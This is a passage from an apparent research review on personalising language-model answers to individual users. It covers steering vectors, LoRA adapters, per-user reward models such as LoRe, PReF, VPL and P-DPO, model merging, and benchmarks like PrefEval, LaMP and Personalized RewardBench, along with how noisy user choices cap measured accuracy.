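Here h is a layer's activations, v₁ and v₂ are the two steering vectors, and α sets the steering strength. The researchers stopped at two values because adding more weakened the effect of each and made the answers less coherent.

The other method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, as they did here, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

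A set of these additions is called an adapter. The researchers trained one adapter for each value using direct preference optimisation, treating the answer that expressed that value as the preferred one. The system then combines the adapters for the two selected values, so 19 adapters can serve any number of users.

### How closely the answers matched the profiles

The final test paired each of 132 dilemmas, held back from training, with all 152 profiles, giving 20,064 answers for each personalisation method. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each value on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's priorities, counting only the values relevant to the dilemma. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Another model judge scored each answer's logic from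 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Rank correlation with profile | Logic score |
|---|---|---|
| No user information | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Steering vectors only | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Selected values and steering vectors | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| LoRA adapters only | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Selected values and LoRA adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

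Selecting values worked better than supplying all 19, and the shorter prompt doesn't fully explain the improvement. In a separate comparison, when the researchers removed the line that named the lower priorities, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile. The prompt apparently needed to include the lower priorities as well as the top ones.

Results were broadly similar for two other models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the correlation was 0.064 without user information, 0.214 with the full profile and 0.354 with selected values. With Qwen3-8B, selected values alone reached 0.541, and adding the adapters raised this only to 0.593. The extra training may therefore help much less when a model follows the prompt well.

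Knowing a user's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation added almost nothing. This fits the Ghent study, in which country and social traits left most of the variation between individuals unexplained. But the comparison put demographics at a disadvantage. The researchers had chosen the profiles for their diversity, which probably made many of the people unusual for their groups. In the value prompts, they also told the model to give advice consistent with the user's values, while in the demographic prompt they only suggested tailoring the framing, examples and practical advice where relevant.

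Self-enhancement values were the hardest to express. Among people whose highest value was power over others, the correlation rose from −0.04 without personalisation to 0.41 with selected values and adapters. Among those who put nature first, it rose from 0.24 to 0.61. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the model's default leans towards caution and concern for others, so it is harder to move towards power or status. The people who valued power gained slightly more from personalisation, 0.45 compared with 0.37, but still ended up with a worse match because the generic answer had fitted them much worse.

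### How people checked the scores

The logic scores fell as personalisation increased, which could mean that the advice was less well reasoned or that the judge marked it down for its content. To find out, the researchers had 52 people rate 299 of the answers, using the same instructions as the judge. People gave the generic answers an average of 4.10, the answers based on selected values 4.04, and those that also used adapters 3.88. The judge's averages for the same groups were 3.97, 3.88 and 3.41. The order was the same in both sets of ratings, but the average fell by 0.22 points from the generic to the most personalised answers when people rated them, and by 0.56 when the judge did.

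Poole and Jahanbakhsh think that the judge was partly penalising the values themselves, although it was instructed not to. For answers based on selected values, it gave 3.68 when both values were personal, such as achievement, and 3.86 when both were social. This difference suggests they may be right, but people may also have overlooked weak reasoning that the judge caught. People hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two people rating the same answer reached only 0.10. A person and the judge reached 0.21, which is also low.

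In another check, 51 people rated, on the six-point scale, how strongly answers expressed particular values. For the two values the system had selected, the average rose from 4.44 in generic answers to 4.62 in personalised ones. Ratings of other values barely changed. The personalisation therefore affected the intended values, but so slightly that many readers might not notice. People's ratings correlated moderately with the model's (0.48).

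This check covered only generic answers and answers based on selected values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh reason that agreement should be at least as good where the values come through more strongly, and that leaving out the adapters kept changes in style from affecting the ratings. But the adapters may have taught the model a style that the rating model scores as if it expressed values. The best result, 0.522, therefore depends on the rating model alone.

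The scoring also depends on the selection step. The same kind of relevance judgement determines which values the system aims for and which ones count in the correlation, so an answer's score doesn't drop when it neglects a value that the classifier missed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that people can disagree about which values a dilemma raises.

The researchers chose not to ask users whether the advice reflected their values, because other qualities of an answer also affect such judgements. The 152 people described in the profiles never saw the advice the models wrote for them.

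## Learning preferences from each user's choices

People often can't explain why they prefer one answer to another, so a description of a user misses preferences that the user has never put into words. Choices between answers can reveal some of them. Most methods that learn from these choices replace the single reward of pooled training with one that also depends on the user, u:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

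Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The features φ(x, y) are scores for different qualities of the answer, and the same features are used for all users. w_u is a short list of weights, one per feature, for how much user u likes or dislikes each quality. The reward is the weighted sum of the features. As in pooled training, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that the user prefers one to the other.

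### Two features, two users

Suppose there are only two features, directness and reassurance. Marta and Jonas, another invented user, both ask how to tell a parent that it is time to stop driving, and they see the same two answers.

| Answer | Directness | Reassurance | Marta's reward (weights 1.0 and 0.2) | Jonas's reward (weights 0.2 and 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

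Marta's reward for A is 1.8 higher than her reward for B, so she should pick A 86% of the time. Jonas's reward for A is 1.0 lower than his reward for B, so he should pick A 27% of the time. A pooled reward model trained on equal numbers of choices from both would predict that users pick A 56% of the time, which is close to a tie and far from either user's actual rate.

A new user, Ines, picks answer A, which is two points more direct, over answer B, which is one point more reassuring. Her weight on reassurance is therefore probably less than twice her weight on directness. In a second pair, C is one point more direct and D is two points more reassuring. She picks D, so her weight on reassurance is probably more than half her weight on directness. A third pair that trades one point of directness for one point of reassurance would show which she cares about more. A pair in which one answer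 was better on both would reveal almost nothing new.

People are inconsistent, so one choice can't rule out any set of weights. Systems instead use logistic regression, which finds the weights that make all of Ines's choices most probable. This needs little data because it estimates only two numbers. Learning the features takes far more data, but that data can come from other people.

### Learning the shared features

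Three research groups proposed this structure at about the same time in 2025. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, also worked out what kind of data it needs. Suppose m raters make n choices each. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, they proved that the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on the whole population stays within a limit proportional to

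√((a/n + b)/m)

where a is how much the model's error varies from one choice to another by the same rater, and b is how much its average error varies between raters. More choices per rater reduce only a/n. If a and b are equal, a developer who has one choice from each of 100 raters can roughly halve the quantity under the root by collecting 9,900 more choices from the same people, or just 100 from new ones. The shared part of the model therefore benefits most from a wide range of raters, although fitting any one person's weights still takes several choices from that person.

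Barreto and colleagues created artificial users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. After ten choices by a new user, their model predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten choices in a prompt, did no better than chance, though this may not hold for newer models or for more typical preferences than a dislike of adverbs. When the researchers learned the features from the same data without recording who had made each choice, fitting weights for each user did no better than the pooled model. A developer who hasn't kept the raters' identities may therefore be unable to add personalisation later.

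*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds on the way recommender systems predict ratings. It treats users' rewards as a table with a row for each user and a column for each possible answer, where nearly all the rewards are unknown. If the table is "low-rank", it is the product of two much smaller tables, one holding each user's weights and the other each answer's features, and a few known rewards are enough to estimate the rest. LoRe calculates the features from the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model produces for an answer. Each user's weights must be positive or zero and add up to 1, so LoRe can represent a user's dislike of a quality only if another feature rewards its absence.

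Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on the PRISM ratings. They learned the features from 643 participants and then fitted weights for another 643, using fewer than four examples per person on average. LoRe predicted 71% of the remaining choices in both groups, while a pooled model predicted 64% in the first group and 61% in the second. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 choices from each new annotator, LoRe's lead over the pooled model was about six points when the features came from 100 choices by each earlier annotator, and about two points when they came from 150.

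PReF, the version in Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues' *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), adds a way to choose which questions to ask. At each step, it uses the weights estimated so far to calculate which difference between two answers would make the user's choice most uncertain, then generates a pair with roughly that difference. In the paper's tests, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

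Once a system has a user's weights, it can apply them without retraining the assistant. The simplest way is best-of-n, in which the assistant writes several answers, the user's reward function scores them and the system returns the top one. Shenfeld and colleagues tried PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is some of the better evidence for these methods because the people whose choices set the weights also judged the results.

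It is less clear that the system had learned anyone's values. The features have no names, and many different sets of features and weights give identical predictions. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label their features, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", as expected given that they had trained the features on simulated users with preferences of that kind. But the method cannot separate values from taste. It can detect how much someone prioritises independence only if the answers differ in how much they favour independence and that difference affects the person's choices.

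### Inferring a hidden description of the user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, took a different approach. In variational preference learning (VPL), a neural network called an encoder reads several of a user's choices and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden list of numbers, z, that stands for the user. The reward model then scores answers using z as well as the prompt. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

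E[log P(choice | z)] − KL(q(z | the user's choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises the encoder for moving its distribution q far from a standard starting distribution p, which discourages it from memorising individual users. For a new user, the system only runs the encoder on their choices, with no further fitting. The spread of q measures how uncertain the system is, and Poddar and colleagues used it to select informative questions.

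They also needed to put different users' rewards on a common scale, because a choice shows which of two rewards is higher but reveals little about their size. One user's rewards might range from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, and training an assistant on both would let the second user dominate. They therefore converted the rewards into bounded scores based on how often an answer would beat others.

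In later comparisons, VPL improved little with more data about a user. Shenfeld and colleagues had a model judge compare each method's answers with unpersonalised ones. VPL won 78% of comparisons after five choices by the simulated user and 80% after both ten and twenty, while PReF rose from 77% to 83% and then 85%. A third method, PAL, reached only 61%. It places each user at an ideal point in a space of answers and scores answers higher the closer they are to that point. The idea still has some appeal, because many people want a moderate amount of detail rather than as much as possible.

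### P-DPO: giving the assistant a code for each user

In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) train the assistant itself to tailor its answers to each user. With a separate reward model, a developer still has to turn scores into answers. Their framework, P-RLHF, gives each user an embedding, a block of learned numbers that the system places in front of the prompt. The model processes this block as if it were a few extra words (ten in their experiments), but it doesn't correspond to real text.

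The embedding can be a shared part plus an individual offset, e_u = e₀ + o_u. It can also be a weighted mix of K shared blocks, e_u = V · w_u, which resembles the low-rank reward models and needs fewer numbers per user. Training adjusts the embeddings and the assistant together by minimising the P-DPO objective:

L = −E[α log σ(Δ_u) + (1 − α) log σ(Δ₀)]

Δ_u = β log(π(y₁ | x, u) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x, u) / π_ref(y₂ | x))

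Here y₁ is the answer the user chose, y₂ is the one they rejected, π is the assistant in training, and π_ref is the model it started from. Δ_u is the difference between the two answers' implied rewards, as in ordinary DPO, except that the assistant also receives the user's embedding. Δ₀ is the same difference with a generic embedding, e₀, in place of the user's.

Each recorded choice therefore contributes to the training twice. The user-specific term trains the assistant to give Marta what she chose. The generic term uses the same choice without identifying her, so it trains the assistant to serve a user it knows nothing about. The balance between the two terms is set by α, a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the method is in effect pooled DPO, and at 1 nothing directly trains the assistant to answer unknown users. Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their first two experiments.

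In one of those experiments, Li and colleagues replaced the choices of ten annotators of Reddit summaries so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. After training, the assistant wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three, even though the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as correct, since someone who always prefers the shorter text should like an empty one best. But a real person who tends to choose shorter summaries still wants a summary, so a consistent pattern in someone's choices may hold only within the range of answers they have seen.

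Li and colleagues also trained on PRISM, where GPT-4o chose the P-DPO answers over those of ordinary DPO in 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons. Both models had received the participants' written self-descriptions, so the embeddings seem to have improved on the descriptions alone. When Kirk and colleagues later tested the method with PRISM's real participants, its advantage over pooled training was small.

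New users are a weak point of the method. A person who joins after training gets the generic embedding, plus any description they have written. Unlike the linear reward models, the method as published has no quick step for learning from a new user's first few choices.

### Merging models trained on opposite preferences

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, avoid estimating anything about the user. They defined three dimensions with two opposite preferences each: expertise (an answer for a child or for a specialist), informativeness (concise or thorough) and style (friendly or unfriendly). They trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model for each of the six preferences, with GPT-4 choosing the answers that fitted. A user then picks one option from each dimension, and the system averages the parameters of the matching copies:

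θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃, with the weights adding up to 1

Averaging the copies works because they share a starting point and stay similar enough for their average to be a functioning model. It also reduces the number of training runs. Ten two-way dimensions would need 20 copies, whereas preparing for every combination in advance would mean covering 1,024 combinations.

GPT-4 gave the merged models the highest average win rate against the other methods, at 55.2%. The merged models also won about 55% of the time when 24 crowdworkers judged them, but a single model trained on all eight combinations of preferences did better, at 58.7%. Users also have to know and state what they want, and they can choose only from preferences that a developer has thought of.

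### Groups and populations

When one person has made too few choices to learn from, a developer can pool the choices of similar people. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a standard response to sparse feedback. In the formula, every member of a group gets the same w. If Ines has made two choices, her group's weights will probably predict her third better than weights fitted to her choices alone. After she has made two hundred, the group's weights mostly add error. For someone unlike the rest of the group, they may do so from the start.

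*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that serves communities instead of individuals. It trains several small language models, each on writing from one community, to work alongside a large general model. Jo explains that the system can match a population by weighting each small model by its community's share of that population, for example the shares of Democrats and Republicans. Developers can add a community without retraining the large model, but they need enough writing that represents it. Jo objects that the approach assumes each small model accurately represents its community, which is hard to check. *Modular Pluralism* acknowledges that people who belong to several communities are a further difficulty.

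Jo's method trains directly on the percentages of people who gave each survey answer. But Jo achieved more than half of the improvement without any training, by spreading the model's probabilities more evenly, with the same setting for every question. Much of the original mismatch was therefore overconfidence. The training also had side effects. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

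Percentages contain no record of who gave which answer, so no amount of such data will show a model what Ines herself thinks.

### When users disagree more, personalisation helps more

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight ways of predicting users' choices on three datasets. In P-SOUPS, which comes from the merging study, each user is GPT-4 instructed to hold one of the six preferences. In Personal-LLM, the users are eight existing reward models. The users are real people only in the third dataset, Reddit summaries, which covers the five annotators who made the most choices.

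| | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which any user disagreed with the others | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% opposed the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Accuracy: one pooled reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Accuracy: a separate reward model per user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Accuracy: shared model with user embeddings | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Accuracy: VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
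| Accuracy: group preference optimisation | 51% | 81% | 59% |

The accuracies are for the largest training sets. The shared model with user embeddings is a reward model built on the same principle as P-DPO, and it did best on all three datasets. It beat pooling by 37 points where users always disagreed, 14 points on Personal-LLM and 4 points for the real annotators. A majority vote among the five annotators would match each of them on 81% to 87% of pairs, so there was little left to personalise.

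Dong and colleagues describe the room for personalisation as the gap between how well a pooled model predicts a user's choices and how consistently that user chooses. The artificial users were perfectly consistent, unlike real people, so the large gains on those datasets are probably an upper limit on what to expect with real users.

Sharing information between users also needed a lot of data before it helped. With 1,000 training examples from P-SOUPS, separate models reached 74% and the shared model only 55%. With 10,000, the shared model reached 83% and separate models 79%. The weakest method, which put the user's three most relevant past choices in the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter model, performed at or near chance on every dataset.

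### Minority users and safety

One of the eight users in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, which is worse than chance. The shared model with embeddings had the best average accuracy and was at least 83% accurate for each of the other seven users, but only 57% accurate for this one. A separate model for this user reached 71%. When most users resemble one another, the features they share may leave out what matters to the one who differs, and average accuracy doesn't show this. VPL's accuracy matched the pooled model's to two decimal places for all eight users, which suggests that it had learned to ignore the hidden variable.

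Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax" on safety and reasoning. They started with a reward model that picked the safer answer 92% of the time on a standard test. After they trained a separate copy for each P-SOUPS user, that figure fell to 82%, and accuracy on reasoning fell from 84% to 77%. There was no loss on the Reddit summaries.

Their own results make it doubtful that personalisation was the cause. The pooled model trained on the same P-SOUPS data fell further, to 70% on safety and 58% on reasoning, and it was also less safe than the personalised model on the other datasets. Training on these preferences lowered the scores, and personalising made the drop smaller. The pooled model may have done worse because it was trained on contradictory choices without information about who made each one. The tests also measured how reward models rank answers, and an assistant trained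 with one might behave differently.

### Few choices, and choices that go out of date

For new users, Dong and colleagues got the best results from group preference optimisation, which can serve individuals despite its name. It trains a small add-on network on many users' choices to predict a person's preferences from a handful of examples. With 30 choices from a new artificial user, it was 83% accurate, close to the 85% of a model trained on that user's full data. Using the model of the most similar existing user gave 73%, slightly worse than pooling. But the same network was near chance on P-SOUPS, so its success may depend on new users being blends of existing ones, as they were in Personal-LLM.

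These methods are hard to test because few datasets contain repeated choices by the same people. PReF learns its features from pairs that several users have judged, but PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to use a language model to generate the missing choices. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL and two other methods on only one of its groups of tasks, because in the others each prompt came from a different user, who had a history but no recorded preferences.

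More capable models haven't solved the problem either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular user. The best model in its comparison, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in all three subject areas, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

Using a single set of weights also assumes that a person wants the same things every time. Xie and colleagues point out that someone's preferred style can depend on the situation. Marta may want a blunt answer about a drug dose but some reassurance about her mother, and a system that averaged the two would be wrong in both cases. One version of PAL handles this by making the ideal point depend on the prompt, though the model then has more to learn.

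Preferences also change over the years. A system with linear weights can quickly refit them to give recent choices more influence, whereas a P-DPO embedding has to be trained again. But if Ines has made only twenty choices, and fifteen of them date from before she changed jobs, giving the old ones less weight leaves the system relying mostly on the other five.

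## What would show that personalisation worked

A developer who reports that a model is personalised could mean at least four things. The model's answers may resemble what the user would have written. They may respect a preference the user has stated. The user may prefer them to generic answers, which the model gives when it has no information about the user. Or the answers may express the user's value priorities.

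An answer can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose Marta has told her assistant that she won't have cameras in her mother's house. A month later, she asks how to keep her mother safe while Marta works nights. The generic answer is a gentle essay that recommends a camera in the hall. The personalised answer is a blunt checklist that tells her to fit rails and night lights and buy a wrist-worn fall alarm. It then tells her to give up the night shifts and move in, on the grounds that daughters have always looked after their mothers.

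| Standard | Question to ask | Result for the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Does it resemble what Marta would write? | Fails. When a colleague asked her the same thing, she wrote: "Get a night carer. Keep your job." |
| Stated preference | Does it leave out cameras? | Passes |
| User's choice | Does she pick it over the generic answer? | Passes. She likes checklists, and the essay annoyed her. |
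| Value priorities | Does it give weight to what matters most to her? | Fails. It appeals to tradition, which she ranks near the bottom, and ignores her wish to run her own life, which she ranks second. |

A long, tender letter that weighed Marta's independence against her mother's care would do better on values, but Marta might still mark it down for its tone. Studies that use different standards can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. Xie and colleagues found no shared evaluation in the field.

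### Resembling what the user would write

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of seven tasks built from records of what people had done. A model has to predict which of two papers a researcher will cite, how many stars a reviewer will give, or which of 15 tags someone will attach to a film. It also has to write headlines, paper titles, email subject lines and tweets in a particular person's style. The correct answer is whatever that person chose or wrote.

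LaMP scores its writing tasks with ROUGE, a family of scores for word overlap. A common version is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. If Marta wrote "Do not move her into a care home now", a model that produced "Move her into a care home now" would score 0.88. A model that produced "Keep her at home with carers for now" would score 0.35, although the second sentence is much closer to what she meant.

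Overlap can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the user. On email subject lines, a small model scored 0.379 without any examples and 0.473 when Salemi and colleagues gave it one random example from the whole pool of users. With well-chosen examples from the user's own emails, it scored 0.587. Nearly half of the gain therefore required no information about the user. *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023) objects more generally that similarity scores cannot separate personalisation from a text's quality or relevance. Researchers still use these scores; *Less Is Personal* (2026), for example, reports ROUGE scores on three of the LaMP tasks.

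Imitation suits a tool that drafts emails in Marta's name better than it suits an adviser, because she asks for advice when she doesn't already know what she would write. Xie and colleagues treat copying a user's behaviour and catering to the user's preferences as separate research problems, though predicting one can help with the other.

### Respecting a stated preference

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, built a benchmark called PrefEval around preferences that are easy to check. In one example, a user who has mentioned disliking jazz later asks what to see in New Orleans, where a generic answer would probably include jazz. The benchmark has 1,000 such pairs of preferences and questions, each in three versions, in which the user states the preference outright, reveals it by accepting or rejecting options, or hints at it while discussing something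 else. Up to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated conversation separate the preference from the question.

A model judge answers four yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it violates the user's preference, acknowledges that preference, invents a preference, and is helpful. The researchers checked 200 of these evaluations by hand and found errors in 5%. The judge's narrow task probably explains much of this accuracy.

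The published scores are for models from 2024 and are a poor guide to current ones, but one result is still informative. After ten turns of conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the user's preference in 7% of restaurant questions, but in 91% when the researchers added a reminder to consider what the user had said. The model could use the preference but rarely did so without a reminder.

PrefEval leaves out everything users don't state. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, point out that users may be unwilling to express a preference, unable to express it, or unaware of having it. The preference also matters to every question in PrefEval, so a model that brought up jazz in every reply would not be penalised. *PairPref* (2026) tests when a remembered preference should guide an answer. Its two annotators agreed on 99.25% of 400 judgements about whether a preference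 applied, but agreed less about candidate replies. Few questions about values are as clear as whether a preference applies. People can quickly check whether a reply follows a rule against cameras, but they could argue at length about whether it gives enough weight to Marta's independence.

### Being preferred to the generic answer

To test whether users prefer personalised answers, researchers need many choices from the same people, and these are expensive to collect. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, simulated them. They gathered eight answers from strong models to each of 10,402 open-ended prompts and had ten existing reward models score every answer. Each simulated user i is a weighted mix of the ten:

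R_i(x, y) = w_i1 · RM_1(x, y) + … + w_i10 · RM_10(x, y)

The weights are random and add up to 1. One setting controls how they vary. When this setting is low, each user's scores nearly match those of a single reward model, and when it is high, all users' scores approach the same average. Researchers can create thousands of users this way and score any new answer for each of them.

These mixed users disagree with each other more than those produced by a common alternative, in which a model chooses on behalf of written personas. A majority of the mixed users chose the same one of the eight answers on about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% for the personas.

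But reward models can disagree in ways that people don't. Their developers trained them to predict what people in general prefer, and a mix of ten has none of the personal circumstances, such as a job or a family, that shape an individual's preferences. Zollo and colleagues offer the benchmark for developing methods. They don't claim that its simulated users behave like real people, and they call human evaluation the gold standard. The simulated population did match Americans' survey answers better than older language models had, but a match across a population is little evidence about individuals. Researchers still use the approach. *PAFO* (2026) tests personalised reward models on 100 such users, with 20 examples each.

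### Testing reward models against a user's needs

*Personalized RewardBench* tests reward models that developers might use to personalise an assistant. Its 2,830 questions, each from a different user, come from *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), a benchmark for personalised question answering. Each question has a rubric listing about five things the user needs from the answer. For one user with a problem at work, the rubric included communication with their supervisor. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. A reward model is correct if it ranks the answer that follows the rubric higher.

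Five annotators rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers met the rubrics. Answers written to follow the rubrics averaged at least 4.84 in each subject area, and the others averaged below 1.5. The best reward model, again Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99% when the researchers supplied the rubric, so it could judge answers well once it knew what the user needed.

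However, the scores of 72% to 76% came from tests that gave the model no information about the user. It did better than chance because individual needs overlap with what most people want. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general, averaging 4.30 to 4.55 for helpfulness, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the others. Even a classifier given only the frequency of common function words in an answer could tell the two kinds apart 61% to 65% of the time. The headline score thus mostly measures general judgement. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a further advantage because it wrote both answers.

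Accuracy fell when the researchers added users' past questions to the prompts of existing reward models. When they trained another model to turn this history into a predicted rubric, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. The predicted rubric is closer to what a personalised system would need to produce.

The benchmark is also a weak guide to which reward model will improve an assistant. The researchers used six reward models to select the best of 16 answers and then to train a small assistant. The rank correlations between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the results were 0.26 and 0.37. With only six models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. The model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both tests.

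### Should the user's own rating be the final test?

Marta chose the checklist even though it went against her priorities. Researchers disagree about whether that choice should settle the matter.

*Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025) holds that only the target user can accurately judge whether an answer fits their preferences and needs. There is a good case for this, since Marta knows things that no profile contains and has to live with the advice. Kirk and colleagues used users' judgements to test personalisation in an experiment with 530 people who had contributed to PRISM two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked and rated them.

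Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not ask users to judge the answers, because users' judgements mix how well an answer fits their values with its other qualities. They counted an answer as a success if it was consistent with the user's measured profile, whether or not the user liked it.

Kirk and colleagues' results give this objection some support. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Among four otherwise equal answers, one that was 100 characters longer would win 34% of the time instead of 25%. After the researchers adjusted for length, more specific answers and more flattering ones still received higher ratings. Each extra point of specificity on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100, and each extra point of sycophancy with a rating 2.2 points higher. GPT-5.4 scored both traits, so the exact differences depend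 on its scoring.

Users were also poor at recognising personalisation. They were more likely to say that an answer felt personalised when it came from a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings than from a model whose prompt described the individual user. In 79% of trials, the answer that felt most personalised was also the user's favourite, so people may call an answer personalised because they like it.

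The choice of preference measure also matters. Ratings and the amounts people said they would pay indicated a preference for the same model 72% of the time. Stated preferences matched behaviour, such as which model a participant chose to talk to first, only about 30% to 39% of the time.

Ratings still have some value, because some people want longer answers and specific advice is often better. Kirk and colleagues also estimated the effect of length and adjusted for it, and the individually trained model kept an advantage over the generic one.

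Profile fit is limited by the short questionnaire it relies on and by how accurately a model interprets each answer. Good scores on invented dilemmas also may not carry over to the questions people really ask. A more fundamental problem is that an answer can match a profile and still be bad advice. The score would stay the same even if Marta read a well-matched answer and said it didn't reflect what she meant.

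Ratings seem the better test of whether personalisation helped, but profile fit seems better for testing whether values were the reason. A useful control for both would be to show Marta one answer personalised for her and one personalised for somebody else. The two would probably be about equally long, fluent and flattering, so a preference for her own would be stronger evidence than a preference for it over the generic answer. Yun and colleagues similarly showed participants answers based on random and opposite values. Marta might still recognise her own answer by its style, so profile fit would remain a useful test.

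### How noise limits a perfect judge

Even if researchers accept users' choices as the test, one recorded choice is an imperfect record of what a user prefers. Suppose that Marta compares the same two answers on two occasions and makes the same choice 80% of the time. Suppose also that she has a stable preference, and that each choice independently matches it with probability p. Her two choices agree when both match the preference or both miss it:

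p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8, so p = (1 + √0.6)/2 ≈ 0.89

A perfect judge, one that always picked the answer Marta stably prefers, would agree with her recorded choice only 89% of the time, because the other 11% of the records are wrong. This is higher than the 80% agreement between two of Marta's own choices because either of those choices could be wrong, whereas a perfect judge makes no errors. A judge that identified her stable preference 75% of the time would agree with her recorded choice 69% of the time.

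The 89% ceiling holds only if every comparison is equally hard. Suppose instead that Marta has a clear favourite in 60% of comparisons and chooses at random in the other 40%. She would still repeat herself 80% of the time, but no judge could predict her random choices better than chance, so the ceiling would be 80%. A repeat rate of 80% is therefore compatible with any ceiling between 80% and 89%.

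Real choices can be less stable than this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The formula then gives a ceiling of 80%, but this is only approximate because participants could also call two answers about the same. The unstable choices were those marked "slightly better", so the researchers tested models only on those marked "much better". This gives cleaner labels but removes the close comparisons, where individual taste may matter most.

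Consistency does not prove validity either. If Marta always picks the longer answer, her choices will be perfectly consistent but contain little information about her values.

Noise can also look like differences between users. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry formula and 0.43 with Elo ratings, a chess system that updates after every result. Users probably do differ, but such a large gap between two scoring methods suggests that the individual rankings are unstable.

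Repeated choices help to separate the two. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on their own initiative around people, has every participant answer 20 of its 1,800 scenarios again and gives more weight to those who answer consistently. This reduces noise, but it also gives less weight to people who were torn between options. Researchers could instead ask everyone three times and record the majority choice. This would raise the ceiling from 89% to 96% under the same assumptions, but it would require three times as many answers.

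## Asking a language model to judge on a user's behalf

Asking every user three times would give cleaner labels, but many research groups can't afford to ask even once. Instead, they often use a personalised judge, a language model that reads a description of a user and predicts which of two answers that user would prefer. This third-person judgement replaces the first-person judgement the user would have given.

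Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, compared language models' judgments on users' behalf with the recorded choices of real people. The models they used are now old, but much of the difficulty they found comes from what the judge is told about the user, which a better model doesn't change.

### From persona to verdict

The test requires a real person whose choice is already recorded. Suppose a PRISM participant rated one answer 85 out of 100 and another 40. The judge receives a persona, which for PRISM consisted of nine facts: age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment, education, marital status and religion. It also receives the participant's question and the two answers, labelled A and B, and is told to pick the one this user would most likely prefer. If it picks the answer rated 85, it agrees with the participant. Agreement is the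 share of cases in which the judge picks the higher-rated answer, and random guessing would score about 50%.

Dong and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers and removed any that the judge model had written, since judges tend to favour their own writing. They also removed refusals, which people usually rate low, and pairs of answers that the participant had rated within ten points of each other.

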